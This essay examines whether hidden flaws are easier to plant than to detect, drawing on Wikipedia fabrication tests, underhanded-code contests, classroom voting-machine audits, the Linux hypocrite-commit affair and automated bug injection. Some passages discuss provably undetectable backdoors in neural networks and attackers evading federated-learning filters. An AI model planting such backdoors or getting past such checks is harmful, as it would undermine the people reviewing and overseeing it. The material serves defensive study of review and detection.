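# Is it easier to plant a hidden flaw than to find one? Evidence from code, cryptography, chips and neural networks

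## What it means for planting to be easier than detecting

People in computer security have long asked whether it is easier to hide a flaw in a complicated object than to find one, and the question now applies to chips and neural networks too. Companies and governments rely on review to catch sabotage. Someone reads the code before release, inspects the chip or tests the cipher. Hiding a flaw may be easier because a saboteur needs only one good hiding place, while the reviewer has to search all of them.

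Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, offers an everyday example. In late 2007 the philosopher P.D. Magnus inserted invented claims into its articles on famous philosophers, for instance that Carl Hempel whittled during departmental talks, and gave editors 48 hours to respond. According to the raw data in Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, editors removed 15 of 36 claims in that time, marked 3 more as doubtful and left 18 alone. When editors did respond, their median response time was two and a quarter hours, according to Anderson's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (2008). Magnus repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and found "surprisingly similar results". But in an earlier test by another academic, Alexander Halavais, volunteers removed every one of his fabrications within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

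Half the falsehoods survived in one test and none did in the other. Both results can be right, because the tests may have differed in ways that matter more than the editors' skill.

A *planted flaw* is a defect that someone, the *planter*, adds on purpose and hopes nobody will notice. The *reviewer*, who may be a person, a software tool or an AI model, looks for it. A *backdoor* is a planted flaw that gives whoever knows of it a hidden power over the system, such as a way to log in without a valid password. Hempel's whittling is a planted flaw but not a backdoor, because it gives nobody any such power. The *trigger* is the rare input or condition that makes a planted flaw take effect. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, treat the trigger as essential and divide every backdoor into four parts: a source of input, a trigger, a payload that runs once the trigger fires, and the privileged state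 that the payload leads to.

Intent is difficult to use in these definitions because it may leave no trace in the object. Thomas and Francillon call a backdoor "deniable" if it looks like an ordinary bug and only non-technical evidence links it to a purpose. They argue that nobody can distinguish such a backdoor from an accident on technical grounds alone. None of the eleven real-world backdoors in their survey was deniable in this sense, though that may have more to do with which backdoors people find than with which ones exist.

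A *reference copy* is a trusted version of the item under review that the reviewer can use for comparison. A reviewer with *black-box access* sees only inputs and outputs, while one with *white-box access* also sees the source code, the circuit, or the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The *detection rate* is the share of planted flaws that the reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean items that the reviewer flags.

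### Four tasks that go by one name

People use "detection" loosely for at least four jobs, and success at one does not carry over to the rest.

The narrowest detection task is deciding whether anyone has tampered with an object. This can be trivial with a reference copy, since comparing the two shows whether the object has changed, but it can be very hard without one. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treat this decision as a statistical test for machine-learning systems. They prove that no universal test, meaning one that works without assumptions about the planter, exists except where the data can take very few distinct values. They add that detectors can still work in specific cases, and such detectors exist.

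Locating a flaw takes more than knowing that one exists. By Thomas and Francillon's definition, an analyst has detected a backdoor only after recovering the trigger and the payload and seeing how one leads to the other. Sometimes analysts know a flaw exists without having to test for it, because it has already caused damage. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack seen in a working model back to the malicious training examples.

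Defenders can also remove a flaw without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes pathogens that nobody has seen. Under some assumptions about the true distribution of the data, its methods provably remove certain backdoors from machine-learning models, including ones that no practical test could detect. Wikipedia has a crude equivalent. The editor who deleted Magnus's claim about Michel Foucault's paintings, three minutes after it appeared, sent a scripted warning against "adding content without citing a reliable source". An editor can apply that rule without knowing whether Foucault painted, but the rule also excludes true sentences that lack a source.

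Prevention by design means trying to build a system so that a planter cannot insert a working flaw. NIST calls this a critical open problem for neural networks when the planter may control the training code. Program verification, which proves that software meets a specification, might also work for neural networks, but the randomness in training makes that harder.

The difference between detecting a flaw and removing it matters most when someone cites an impossibility result. A proof that nobody can reliably tell whether a system has a hidden flaw doesn't rule out removing the flaw without detecting it first.

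### Three meanings of "easier"

Often "easier" means less labour or less money. A false sentence that takes a minute to type may take an afternoon in a library to check. Similarly, Thomas and Francillon observe that most real software backdoors are still found through laborious manual analysis. But the comparison should also include the effort of gaining access. NIST notes that attacks which corrupt a model's training are difficult to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over the training process. In software, an attacker may spend years earning the trust needed to commit a flaw that takes an hour to write.

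The claim that planting takes less skill than detecting is separate from the claim that it takes less labour. It means that a planter can get past a reviewer who is at least as skilled. A dull search through a million lines, for example, takes a lot of labour but little skill. In Magnus's test, a professional philosopher wrote the false claims, and one of the editors who caught him removed three of them within 45 minutes of their insertion. That editor's user page described mostly vandal patrol and minor edits, so the editor presumably knew less about Hempel than the planter did, but the claims looked wrong for reasons that had little to do with philosophy.

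The strictest meaning is mathematical. A theorem may show that no efficient detection method exists, meaning roughly one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives such results for neural networks and other classifiers, and criticizes most earlier work for using "undetectable" only colloquially. Such a theorem covers every efficient detection method, including those not yet invented, which no experiment can do. But it rests on cryptographic assumptions and applies only to the constructions and kind of access it specifies. It does not show that anyone has planted such a flaw, or that typical planted flaws resemble it.

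### Five conditions that decide the comparison

A reference copy probably helps the reviewer more than anything else on this list. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, so an editor can look at one new sentence instead of rereading the whole biography. For software that comes without source code, Thomas and Francillon similarly recommend comparing successive versions to find the one in which the suspicious part first appears, then asking whether there was a legitimate reason for the change. The comparison shows only what changed, so the reviewer still has to judge why. Comparison also fails if the planter has already altered the reference copy, and there may be no clean copy of a neural network that an outside supplier trained from scratch.

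The planter may hold a secret key. Suppose a backdoor opens for anyone who types a certain word. A reviewer can find the word by reading the code, or perhaps by trying enough words. Now suppose it opens only for a valid digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Guessing is then hopeless, and even a reviewer who understands the mechanism cannot open the backdoor. This use of cryptography makes it possible to prove that a backdoor is undetectable.

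How hard a flaw is to find also depends greatly on whether the reviewer knows it is there. Judges in an underhanded code contest, where entrants hide misbehaviour in readable programs, know that every entry conceals something, whereas reviewers at work mostly look at clean material. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an image-search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets were present half the time, and 30% when they were present 1% of the time. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are prone to the same lapse, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, searchers mainly become more reluctant to say "yes", not worse at seeing, so false alarms usually fall while misses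 rise.

It is unclear how far this applies to code review. Caruso and colleagues also describe studies with road hazards and blood cells in which the drift did not appear when searchers got no feedback on their answers. Code reviewers rarely learn what they missed, so the drift may not affect them either. Still, a reviewer's detection rate in a test where half the items contain a flaw probably overstates how well they would do in practice.

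Whether planting is easier also depends on who moves first and on each side's budget. A planter who can study the reviewer's test before acting will design around it. NIST reports this pattern in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model. Developers built filters to exclude malicious contributions, and determined attackers got past them by treating the filter as another constraint to satisfy. The reviewer has the advantage when the planter must commit first. A flaw in a chip that has already shipped must withstand every inspection method that anyone invents later. Budgets matter too. An editor marked Magnus's false claim about David Hume as doubtful about 52 hours after he planted it, which counts as a miss under his 48-hour limit.

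The last condition is how much harm a false alarm does. A reviewer can flag something on weak evidence if a mistake only wastes ten minutes of a colleague's time. When a mistake would mean scrapping a batch of chips or wrongly accusing an employee of sabotage, the reviewer needs stronger evidence and will miss more flaws. The next calculation shows how quickly this condition comes to outweigh the others.

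### The arithmetic of rare flaws and repeated planting

Take 1,000 changes to a piece of software, one of which contains a planted flaw, and a reviewer with a 50% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. On average the reviewer flags the planted flaw half the time, which contributes 0.5 correct flags. The 999 clean changes contribute 9.99 wrong ones. The share of flags that are right is therefore

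0.5 / (0.5 + 9.99) ≈ 0.048,

or about one in 21. In general, if a fraction *p* of items contain a flaw, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Catching more of the planted flaws makes a reviewer's flags only slightly more reliable. A reviewer who catches every planted flaw but keeps the 1% false-alarm rate is right in about one flag in 11. If the detection rate stays at 50% and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, one flag in three is right. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* argues that when break-ins to computer networks are rare, the false-alarm rate is what limits the software that watches for them.

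Whether a one-in-21 chance is useful depends on what happens to the flagged changes next. The reviewer has cut 1,000 suspects to about ten, and a flagged change is about 48 times likelier to contain the flaw than one picked at random. If a careful second look takes a day per change, checking them all takes about ten days and gives an even chance of catching the planter. A bank might accept that workload, but a volunteer project could not spare the time.

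The second calculation shows how much the planter's chance of success depends on the number of flaws that must survive, even when the reviewer's detection rate stays the same. If a plan needs five separate flaws to survive, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching each one independently, the chance that all five get through is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If any one of the five is enough, the planter fails only when the reviewer catches them all, and so succeeds about 97% of the time. Even a reviewer who catches each flaw only 10% of the time is more likely than not to catch at least one once there are seven.

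All of this assumes that the reviewer catches each flaw independently. But reviewers have blind spots, and a planter may use the same trick five times. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of one kind of flaw and 10% of another, and the planter picks one kind at random for all five flaws. The average detection rate is still 50%, but all five flaws now survive about 30% of the time. Catches can also be linked because finding one flaw gives the reviewer a reason to check everything else from the same source.

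| How the reviewer's catches relate (each flaw caught half the time on first inspection) | All five flaws survive | At least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 97% |
| Independent, but one catch exposes the rest | 3% | 3% |
| 90% for one kind of flaw, 10% for another | 30% | 70% |
| All caught or all missed together | 50% | 50% |

A shared blind spot hurts the reviewer if the planter needs every flaw to survive, but helps the reviewer if the planter needs only one. If the planter knows where the blind spot is and puts the flaws there, all five survive 59% of the time. Catching one flaw can also expose the others, which only helps the reviewer and may explain why the two Wikipedia tests had different results. In Magnus's test, six of the 15 removals came in two runs of three, each made by a single editor. Anderson reports that Magnus had tried to keep his edits from leading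 to one another, and that editors looking for vandalism still fixed 20 to 25% of them. If Halavais's edits were easier to connect, one suspicious editor could have removed them all.

The same caution applies to adding reviewers. Two reviewers who each catch half of all flaws will together catch 75% if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they miss the same flaws. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews image-search experiments in which putting two searchers on the same task did not improve detection of rare targets.

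## Contests in hiding malicious behaviour in readable code

Since 2004, programmers have held public contests in planting flaws. Entrants write a short, clear program that misbehaves in a specified way, and judges read it to see whether they would have trusted it. Programmers call such code *underhanded*. It is easy to read, unlike obfuscated code, which is deliberately so hard to read that a reviewer can reject it without understanding it.

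In *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, Wheeler (2020) traces these contests back to Daniel Horn's Obfuscated V Contest. In *The Obfuscated V contest*, Horn (2004) asked for a program that tallies votes for Bush, Kerry and Nader but favours one of them, either always or only on 2 November, the day of that year's US presidential election. Programs designed to miscount only on election day had to count correctly in a trial run on 1 November. The next day the judges read the programs, picked the one that looked most correct and ran it. It won if it miscounted; otherwise, they tried the next most convincing one.

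Of the 40 entries that Wheeler later studied, only nine took the option of miscounting only on election day. He notes that good tests would expose the other 31, because they give wrong totals in ordinary use. These nine would pass every test on any other date, unless the tester thought to change the computer's clock.

### Flaws that look like accidents

Scott Craver, a professor of information security at Binghamton University, took up Horn's idea in 2005 with the Underhanded C Contest, which ran until 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. He chose C, an old and permissive programming language, because it gives people "plentiful opportunities to mess everything up at the hardware level", as he wrote in the contest's *FAQ*.

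The rules reward short, readable programs. An entry scores higher if it still looks innocent in an editor that colours the different parts of the code, and higher still if the flaw, once found, could pass for an honest mistake. Thomas and Francillon call this last property deniability. Contest entrants can write deniable flaws when asked, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why such flaws are absent from that survey of real backdoors.

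*2008 Winners* (Craver, 2009) reports that the 2008 Underhanded C Contest drew a record number of entries, over 100. Entrants had to write a program that blacked out parts of an image but left the hidden content recoverable. Many used one of two standard approaches, though Craver adds that working out what all the entries did "wasn't easy". The winning program, which was 55 lines long, appeared to black out the picture perfectly, but the file kept a trace of how bright each pixel had been. The contest's write-up describes this entry as exemplifying the ideal of code that is "extremely simple, innocent, obvious, and wrong".

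Some of the best entries require no deep knowledge of computers. In 2009 the Underhanded C Contest asked for a luggage-routing program that loses a bag when a check-in clerk types the right comment. The winner's flaw depended on a missing comma in 99 lines of code, and a runner-up's on a missing character in 71. The judges called the runner-up's trick "a visual ploy rather than a technical ploy", according to the contest's results page. They gave such errors of perception as much credit as errors that exploit the machine's inner workings.

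In 2014, entrants wrote surveillance software for a social network and hid code in it that alerted the people being watched. Craver (2015), in *2014 Winners*, reports staring at one very short entry for some time without finding the bug. The bug was in a routine that the entrant had left out of the program and described only in a comment at the top.

Craver designed the task for the last contest, in 2015, with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. In the task's scenario, two countries have agreed to dismantle warheads, and inspectors must confirm that each warhead contains real fissile material without learning its design. They rely on a program that compares a radiation scan with a reference scan and outputs only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write a version that would normally work correctly but output "yes" for a fake under special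 conditions that the host country could create.

*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports that more than 40 people entered and about a third of them used the same trick. They made a calculation produce an undefined result, which behaves unexpectedly when C compares it with other numbers. Most of these entries missed the shortlist. Some relied on contrived conditions or assumed that the host could tamper with the input. Others did arithmetic, such as division, without the usual safety check, which alarms any experienced C programmer.

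The judges also considered whether the trigger was realistic. Some entries were triggered by an unusual scan, others by a change to the computer itself, such as a wrong clock setting. Inspection experts told Craver that they couldn't completely rule out tampering with the computer, given who would have physical custody of it. But several entries lost points because they needed scans with values so extreme that no real object would produce them.

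Linus Åkesson won with about 60 lines of code in which two parts of the program use different formats for storing numbers. This mismatch compresses the differences between scans, so a warhead with most of its material removed can still match. The rest of the program is a standard method of comparing signals, so the mismatch is the only thing that could make a reader suspicious.

### What the judges' difficulty is worth

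The contests did not measure how often reviewers miss planted flaws, so these stories don't show that reviewers usually miss them. To measure a detection rate, the judges would have had to record how many flaws they found before opening the entrants' explanations. They could easily have done this in 2015, when entrants had to put the explanation in a separate "spoiler" file. None of the published results includes such a record or the time the judges spent on each program.

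The judges had an easier job than ordinary code reviewers. They knew that every entry had a flaw and what kind of harm to look for, such as a miscounted vote or a faked warhead, and each program was short enough to read in one sitting. Because no entry was clean, the only false alarm a judge could raise was about the wrong line in a flawed program.

The selection of published entries biases the evidence in the opposite direction. The Underhanded C Contest's site shows the winners, runners-up and a few other entries. Wheeler asked for the complete set but had not received it when he wrote. Readers therefore see the flaws that most impressed the judges and hear little about the dozens the judges may have spotted at once.

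### Five countermeasures against forty entries

Horn did publish every entry that his contest scored, so Wheeler could study failures as well as successes. Wheeler worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, and wanted to know whether simple precautions would stop underhanded code. He had found no evidence that anyone had measured this.

Wheeler began by locating the flaw in each program, using the organiser's one-sentence explanations as hints, but still found some flaws hard to locate. In four cases the published explanation was wrong, misleading or did not match the code. The organiser clearly misdiagnosed one flaw, blaming a confusion between a letter and a digit when the fault was in the arithmetic. Another explanation looks loosely worded. A third omitted an instruction to the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable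 program. The fourth program had no flaw in its published form, so Wheeler dropped it, leaving 40 programs.

Twenty-five of the 40 belonged to just five families:

- Nine misused macros, which are text substitutions that C makes before compiling.
- Seven confused letters with digits, such as a lowercase L with a 1.
- Five read or wrote outside the memory set aside for them.
- Two hid working code inside what looked like a comment.
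- Two confused the symbol for setting a value with the symbol for comparing values, the slip that someone tried to plant in the Linux kernel in 2003.

Wheeler then picked five countermeasures and went through each entry. His totals are below, with some entries caught by more than one countermeasure.

| Countermeasure | Entries caught, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Compiler warnings, with many optional ones switched on | 15 |
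| Strict limits on macros | 9 |
| A ban on names that look like digits | 8 |
| A tool that watches memory use while the program runs | 5 |
| Coloured code, plus reformatting that keeps code and comments apart | 2 |
| At least one of the five | 30 |

Ten entries escaped detection. Wheeler judged that six would have made a human reviewer suspicious anyway, because of strange constructions or needless repetition. Another should have triggered a compiler warning about misleading layout but didn't because of a compiler bug, which he reported. By his count, that leaves three, or 7.5%, that were neither detectable nor suspicious, or four including the one the compiler missed.

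The three looked like ordinary slips. One program prepared only part of a table, one treated a number as the wrong type, and one checked for the same letter twice instead of checking for both lowercase and uppercase. Wheeler suggests an additional check for each. They had scored only 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7 out of 10 in the contest, while the top-scoring entries in both categories drew compiler warnings. Horn's judges evidently rewarded something other than resistance to tools, and entrants had little reason to worry about tools in a contest decided by reading.

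The figure of 30 out of 40 is limited as evidence because Wheeler chose the countermeasures after seeing the entries, as he acknowledges. He says he only wanted to show that a small set of simple measures can often work, and the method is fair for that purpose. But it doesn't show how well the same five countermeasures would work against new entries, and he didn't test them on another contest.

The compiler was also the only countermeasure he ran on every entry. For the others, he mostly judged what they would have done, and half of the 30 catches rest on that judgment alone. The 15 compiler catches are stronger evidence, because he counted a warning only if it pointed directly at the planted flaw. But his compiler was more than a decade newer than the ones Horn's rules specified, an advantage a reviewer gets when the planter has to commit first.

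Wheeler tested no clean programs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, but there are signs it could be high. Many entries drew warnings for honest mistakes unrelated to the planted flaw, and a reviewer who didn't already know the planted flaw would have had to sort through those too. Wheeler also cites Les Hatton, who applied a well-known set of safety rules for C to real programs and found the ratio of real problems to false alarms "unacceptably low".

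Wheeler noticed that the flaws became easier to find as he worked through the contest entries. This could be because the entries were roughly sorted from hardest to easiest, but he suspects that practice also helped. He proposes training reviewers on samples of underhanded code.

### Two constraints at once

Wheeler's main argument is that the planter has to write code that does a specific wrong thing but looks as though it does the right thing. Either is easy alone, but few changes do both. Most ways of making a vote counter cheat would look strange to a programmer, and most innocent-looking mistakes would only crash it or miscount votes at random.

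A program may contain few usable places to hide a flaw, although the usual picture is that the planter can use the whole program and the reviewer must search all of it. Planters also tend to find the same places; in 2015, a third of entrants used the same trick. A rule against one family of tricks therefore removes many hiding places at once, in every program it covers. Reviewers also no longer have to spot details that are easy to miss when tired, such as a lowercase L.

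The 2015 contest shows how further requirements narrow the choice of flaws. The flaw had to stay inactive in ordinary use, be triggered by something a host country could really do, and pass for an accident if anyone found it. Over 40 people tried, and Craver's comments on the runners-up often criticise unrealistic triggers and suspicious detours, but Åkesson's entry met all three requirements. Tools and constraints make good entries rarer but not impossible, and someone planting a real flaw could work on it for much longer than a contest allows.

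Planters can also learn which countermeasures they face. Wheeler recommends publishing some and keeping the details of others private, so that a planter can't check a flaw against the full set beforehand. This seems sensible for a defence agency but is harder for a volunteer project whose tools are all public.

### Closing off tricks in Solidity

The developers of Solidity, a language for programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain, have used contests to improve the language. The call for entries to the first Underhanded Solidity contest, in 2017, listed Solidity's lead developer, Christian Reitwiessner, among the judges (Stalder, 2017). Wheeler quotes Reitwiessner as saying that many entrants reused the name of a built-in feature for something else. The developers had added warnings about this shortly before the contest, and afterwards they worked on extending them. Another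 common trick relied on the fact that money can reach a program without triggering its bookkeeping. Reitwiessner thought this problem was "quite tricky" to solve by changing the language.

The winning entry in the 2020 Underhanded Solidity Contest used invisible characters that reverse the direction of text, so a person sees the code in a different order from the one the compiler reads. In *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest* (Heintel, 2020), Reitwiessner comments that Solidity could block this by forbidding such changes of direction from running past the end of a comment. Eleven months later, researchers announced that the same family of tricks worked in many other languages. *Hiding Vulnerabilities in Source Code* (Schneier, 2021) reports that they had held the news back for 99 days while many makers of compilers, editors and code repositories added defences. Once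 a tool flags such characters, spotting this trick no longer depends on the reader's skill.

The 2022 contest produced the clearest case of reviewers failing. Entrants had to write a currency exchange that looks fair but allows manipulation. According to Heintel (2022), in *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022*, none of the judges could find the winner's trick without the spoiler file, though they found seven other weaknesses in the program. The trick depended on the order in which Solidity performs certain steps, which its documentation describes but few programmers think about. The judges add that a good test would "definitely" have caught it, as would a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on masses of random inputs.

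How bad is it that a panel of professionals missed this flaw completely? The judges chose the entry from 18 that qualified, partly because it had fooled them. Suppose they could find the flaw in 90% of such entries, independently each time. The chance that at least one of the 18 would beat them is

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85.

Even a very good panel would usually end up with a winner whose flaw nobody could find. The result shows that such flaws exist and that a motivated entrant can write one in a few weeks, but it provides almost no evidence about the other 17 entries.

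Better languages may leave fewer ways to hide malicious behaviour, although the contests provide only weak evidence for that. Wheeler mentions a contest for Rust, which has an unusually strict compiler, that had no entrants. Perhaps Rust made the task too hard, or perhaps too few people heard about the contest.

### Cryptography, where the reader has to be a specialist

In the Underhanded Crypto Contest, which began in 2014, entrants had to put backdoors in the design or code of cryptographic systems. Caudill (2015) explains in *On the Underhanded Crypto Contest* that he and his co-organiser, Taylor Hornby, wanted to show reviewers how these flaws get in "and hopefully how to detect them". The first round had 16 entries and eight judges, according to *The Underhanded Crypto Contest* by Caudill, Hornby and Arcieri.

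The runner-up that year submitted a login protocol with a supposed improvement to one calculation. The new calculation is almost always right, but it gives a wrong answer in a rare case that an attacker can exploit. Random tests would almost never hit that case. A reviewer has to understand what makes the original protocol secure to see the danger by reading the code.

The Underhanded Crypto Contest, a smaller competition, had only five entries in 2015. Both winners weakened the random numbers on which a system's secrecy depends. One altered GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, and the other altered a password check. Each change looked like a security improvement, according to the contest's slides. The programs run normally and their output looks normal, but an attacker can predict the random numbers more easily, which general-purpose compiler warnings don't check for.

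Wheeler concludes that cryptographic code needs deep review by specialists. But he did not examine these entries in detail, and they do not divide cleanly into language tricks and cryptographic ones. The 2014 winner, John Meacham, who had also won the 2008 Underhanded C Contest, relied partly on a quirk in how C handles true-or-false values. A rule about those values might have exposed the trick without any cryptographic review.

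This is also why Wheeler thinks simple tools are worth having in fields where they can't catch the worst flaws. There are few specialists, and if tools find the misplaced symbols, the specialists have more time to check whether the random numbers are really random.

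## Experiments in which people and tools search code for planted bugs

A graduate course in computer security at Rice University in 2003 came much closer to measuring a detection rate than the contest, whose judges kept no count of the flaws they found before reading the explanations. The course used Hack-a-Vote, a simplified electronic voting machine with about 2,000 lines of code. For two weeks, students worked in pairs, playing corrupt developers paid to rig an election without getting caught. Each pair then had a week to audit the altered programs of two other pairs.

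Some of the planted flaws changed the vote totals. Others let people vote without a valid PIN, revealed who had voted for whom, or disabled voting terminals. Several pairs had thought about how officials would test the machine and made flaws that would not show up in a short trial.

Two pairs audited each program. All but one of the flaws were found by at least one pair, and about two-thirds were found by both. The average pair's detection rate is halfway between these two shares, at a little over 80%. If pairs at that level miss flaws independently, both will miss the same flaw about 3% of the time, which fits a class where only one flaw escaped. So the results don't suggest that pairs tended to miss the same flaws, though one class is too small to rule that out.

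In a few of these catches, auditors noticed a flaw without working out what it did. One such flaw could drop a candidate from the final tally. These wouldn't count as detections under Thomas and Francillon's strict definition. That distinction might not matter to an election official, since an unexplained change to the vote counter is reason enough not to use the machine.

The teachers concluded that it is easy to compromise such a system and difficult for auditors to find the damage. The auditors seem to have done better than that conclusion suggests. They found about four in five flaws with half a week per program, while each pair had two weeks to plant flaws in one program.

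The auditors had unusual advantages. They had just spent two weeks working with the same program, which was short, clean and well commented, and the rules forbade the planters from rewriting large parts of it. But the auditors were students with other classes, and they had to rely on their memory of the original code because the teachers banned any direct comparison with it. Every program contained a flaw, so the exercise did not measure how often auditors raise false alarms about clean programs.

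### A hundred lines and a warning

Ka-Ping Yee designed Pvote, a voting program, to be as secure and as easy to check as possible. He and David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked reviewers to examine it, and for part of the review they deliberately added a flaw. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces Wagner's account of the conditions, which he posted so that others could try the same search. The post doesn't include the original reviewers' results, but it shows how much help a reviewer can get.

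Yee and Wagner told the reviewers that a particular 100-line region contained at least one bug. The reviewers had the design principles and a long written argument for why the program was secure, and they could question Yee and Wagner. Yee warned them to treat him and Wagner as adversaries who might lie. But he promised true answers to any factual question the reviewers could in principle check themselves, such as how the programming language behaves, which saved time without giving away the bug.

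Yee and Wagner had a harder job than contest entrants in one respect, because they had to fit their flaw into code written to be secure. An entrant can build a whole program around the flaw. Their position was closer to that of a dishonest employee. Yee and Wagner chose a bug that the usual pre-election test would miss, in which officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals.

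When Wagner posted the challenge, he cut the part of the written security argument that contained the original code, because anyone who compared the two versions would have found the bug quickly. The Rice teachers had banned comparison for the same reason. Both exercises would have been pointless with a reference copy, which most software projects routinely keep.

### Reviewers who have had no warning

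The Rice students and the Pvote reviewers knew that someone had tampered with the code. A study published in 2013 was closer to ordinary code review. Its researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None of them found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities, which suggests that the typical detection rate was below about 70%, but not that it was tiny. If every developer had a 60% chance of finding each vulnerability, independently, the chance of one developer finding all seven would be 0.6^7, or about 3%, and the chance that nobody in a group of 30 did so would be about 43%. At 70% per vulnerability, the chance that nobody found all seven would be only about 8%.

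The study also found that developers who reported more real vulnerabilities tended to report more false ones. Some of the difference between reviewers may therefore come from how willing they are to flag something rather than how well they understand the code. If so, a manager could raise the detection rate by asking reviewers to flag more, but false alarms would also increase.

In another experiment, developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, a very common vulnerability. Many who missed the flaw at first found it once the experimenters told them it was there, but 60 participants still missed it. Developers also did better when the code made a possible attack easy to see.

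Some reviewers may not think about security unless prompted. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 people, most of whom develop security-sensitive software, and asked what they focus on when reviewing code. Only nine mentioned security. Once the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. Neither number is very reliable, because people forget to list things they do and claim to do things they know they should. But a gap that wide suggests reviewers look for security flaws less often than they report.

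### The Linux experiment

Testing unwarned reviewers at their real work requires planting flaws in a real project. In 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota tried this with the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Using false names, they sent the kernel's maintainers a handful of small changes that each appeared to fix a minor problem but were meant to introduce a new flaw. They called such changes "hypocrite commits" and said they would stop any bad one before it entered the code. They concluded that someone could get flaws past the maintainers this way, and a leading security conference accepted their paper for 2021.

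Linux's technical advisory board reached a different conclusion. It identified five changes and found that the maintainers had rejected or ignored the bad ones. One of the five was correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. On either account, five changes are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

In April 2021, after more changes from the same research group raised suspicion, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman barred the university from contributing. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper. The university's ethics board had decided that the work was not research on human subjects, which many kernel developers found hard to accept. The maintainers had spent time on worthless changes without agreeing to take part, and a mistake could have put a flaw into software that millions of people use.

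The maintainers were not warned about this experiment, which was both its main scientific strength and what made it objectionable. A warning would have changed how they read the code, which is what the researchers wanted to observe. An experimenter can instead get permission from a project's leaders but leave the individual reviewers unwarned, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails, but the Minnesota researchers did not do this.

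Five suspicious changes, which can't have taken long to write, led kernel developers to recheck more than 400 earlier changes from the university. Most were fine and a few dozen needed fixing, as one might expect from honest work. The planters also lost every later chance to contribute.

### Planting bugs by the thousand

Researchers once had too few known bugs for testing bug-finding tools. For an earlier test, researchers took about six months to assemble 14 well-documented real bugs. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that plants bugs automatically. It can add a bug to a 13,000-line program in about 15 seconds, and each bug comes with an input that triggers it, which shows that the bug is real.

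A typical LAVA bug makes the program corrupt its own memory when four bytes of the input have one exact value out of about 4.3 billion possibilities, so ordinary use almost never triggers it. The team put 2,265 such bugs into four small programs, a set now called LAVA-M, and gave two tools five hours on each program. One tool was a fuzzer, and the other used symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead to each part of the program.

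The fuzzer found 16 bugs and the symbolic tool found 27, including two that both found. Together they found 41 of the 2,265 bugs, or less than 2%. This overall rate is a poor summary because 2,136 of the bugs were in one program, *who*. In the other three programs, the tools found 23 of 129 bugs, or 18%. Many of the bugs in *who* also shared a location, and the symbolic tool could find only one bug per location.

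A smaller test by Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues shows how much a fuzzer's success depends on the rarity of the trigger. They made copies of one program, each with a single bug. The fuzzer found 11 of the 14 bugs that any of about two million values would trigger, but none of the 12 that required one exact value. The symbolic tool's results didn't depend on the size of the range in this way, because solving for one value is no harder than solving for any of a million. It was limited by how far into the program it could get.

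Later tools did much better on the same four programs. The table combines the 2016 results with those in *Angora* (2018), which introduced the Angora fuzzer and compared it with an earlier one, Steelix.

| Program | Bugs planted | Two tools together (2016), 5 hours each | Steelix, 5 hours | Angora, 10 to 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *uniq* | 28 | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| *base64* | 44 | 14 | nearly all | 44 |
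| *md5sum* | 57 | 2 | 28 | 57 |
| *who* | 2,136 | 18 | 194 | 1,443 |

Angora found 69% of the listed bugs, plus 103 that LAVA's creators had planted but failed to trigger. *Fuzzing with Quantitative and Adaptive Hot-Bytes Identification* (2023) reports that a tool called Finch found 2,229 bugs in *who* within 24 hours. This is more than the official list contains because Finch also found unlisted bugs.

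The detection rate on the same set of planted bugs rose from under 2% to nearly 100% in seven years. Part of that increase came from real progress in fuzzing. But the planter could not change the bugs after 2016, and every toolmaker knew what they looked like.

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested eight fuzzers, using more than 80 years of processor time in total. AFL, a popular fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs unaided, and 655 after the researchers gave it a list of the constants in the program. For most of the bugs, the triggering value was already in the code, so AFL only had to try it. Like Wheeler's ban on confusing names, the list is a simple defence against a known type of bug.

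### Are a machine's bugs like a person's?

Bundt and colleagues also checked whether the fuzzers found any accidental bugs. The programs were slightly out of date, and those versions had at least 50 publicly reported bugs. The fuzzers found none of them.

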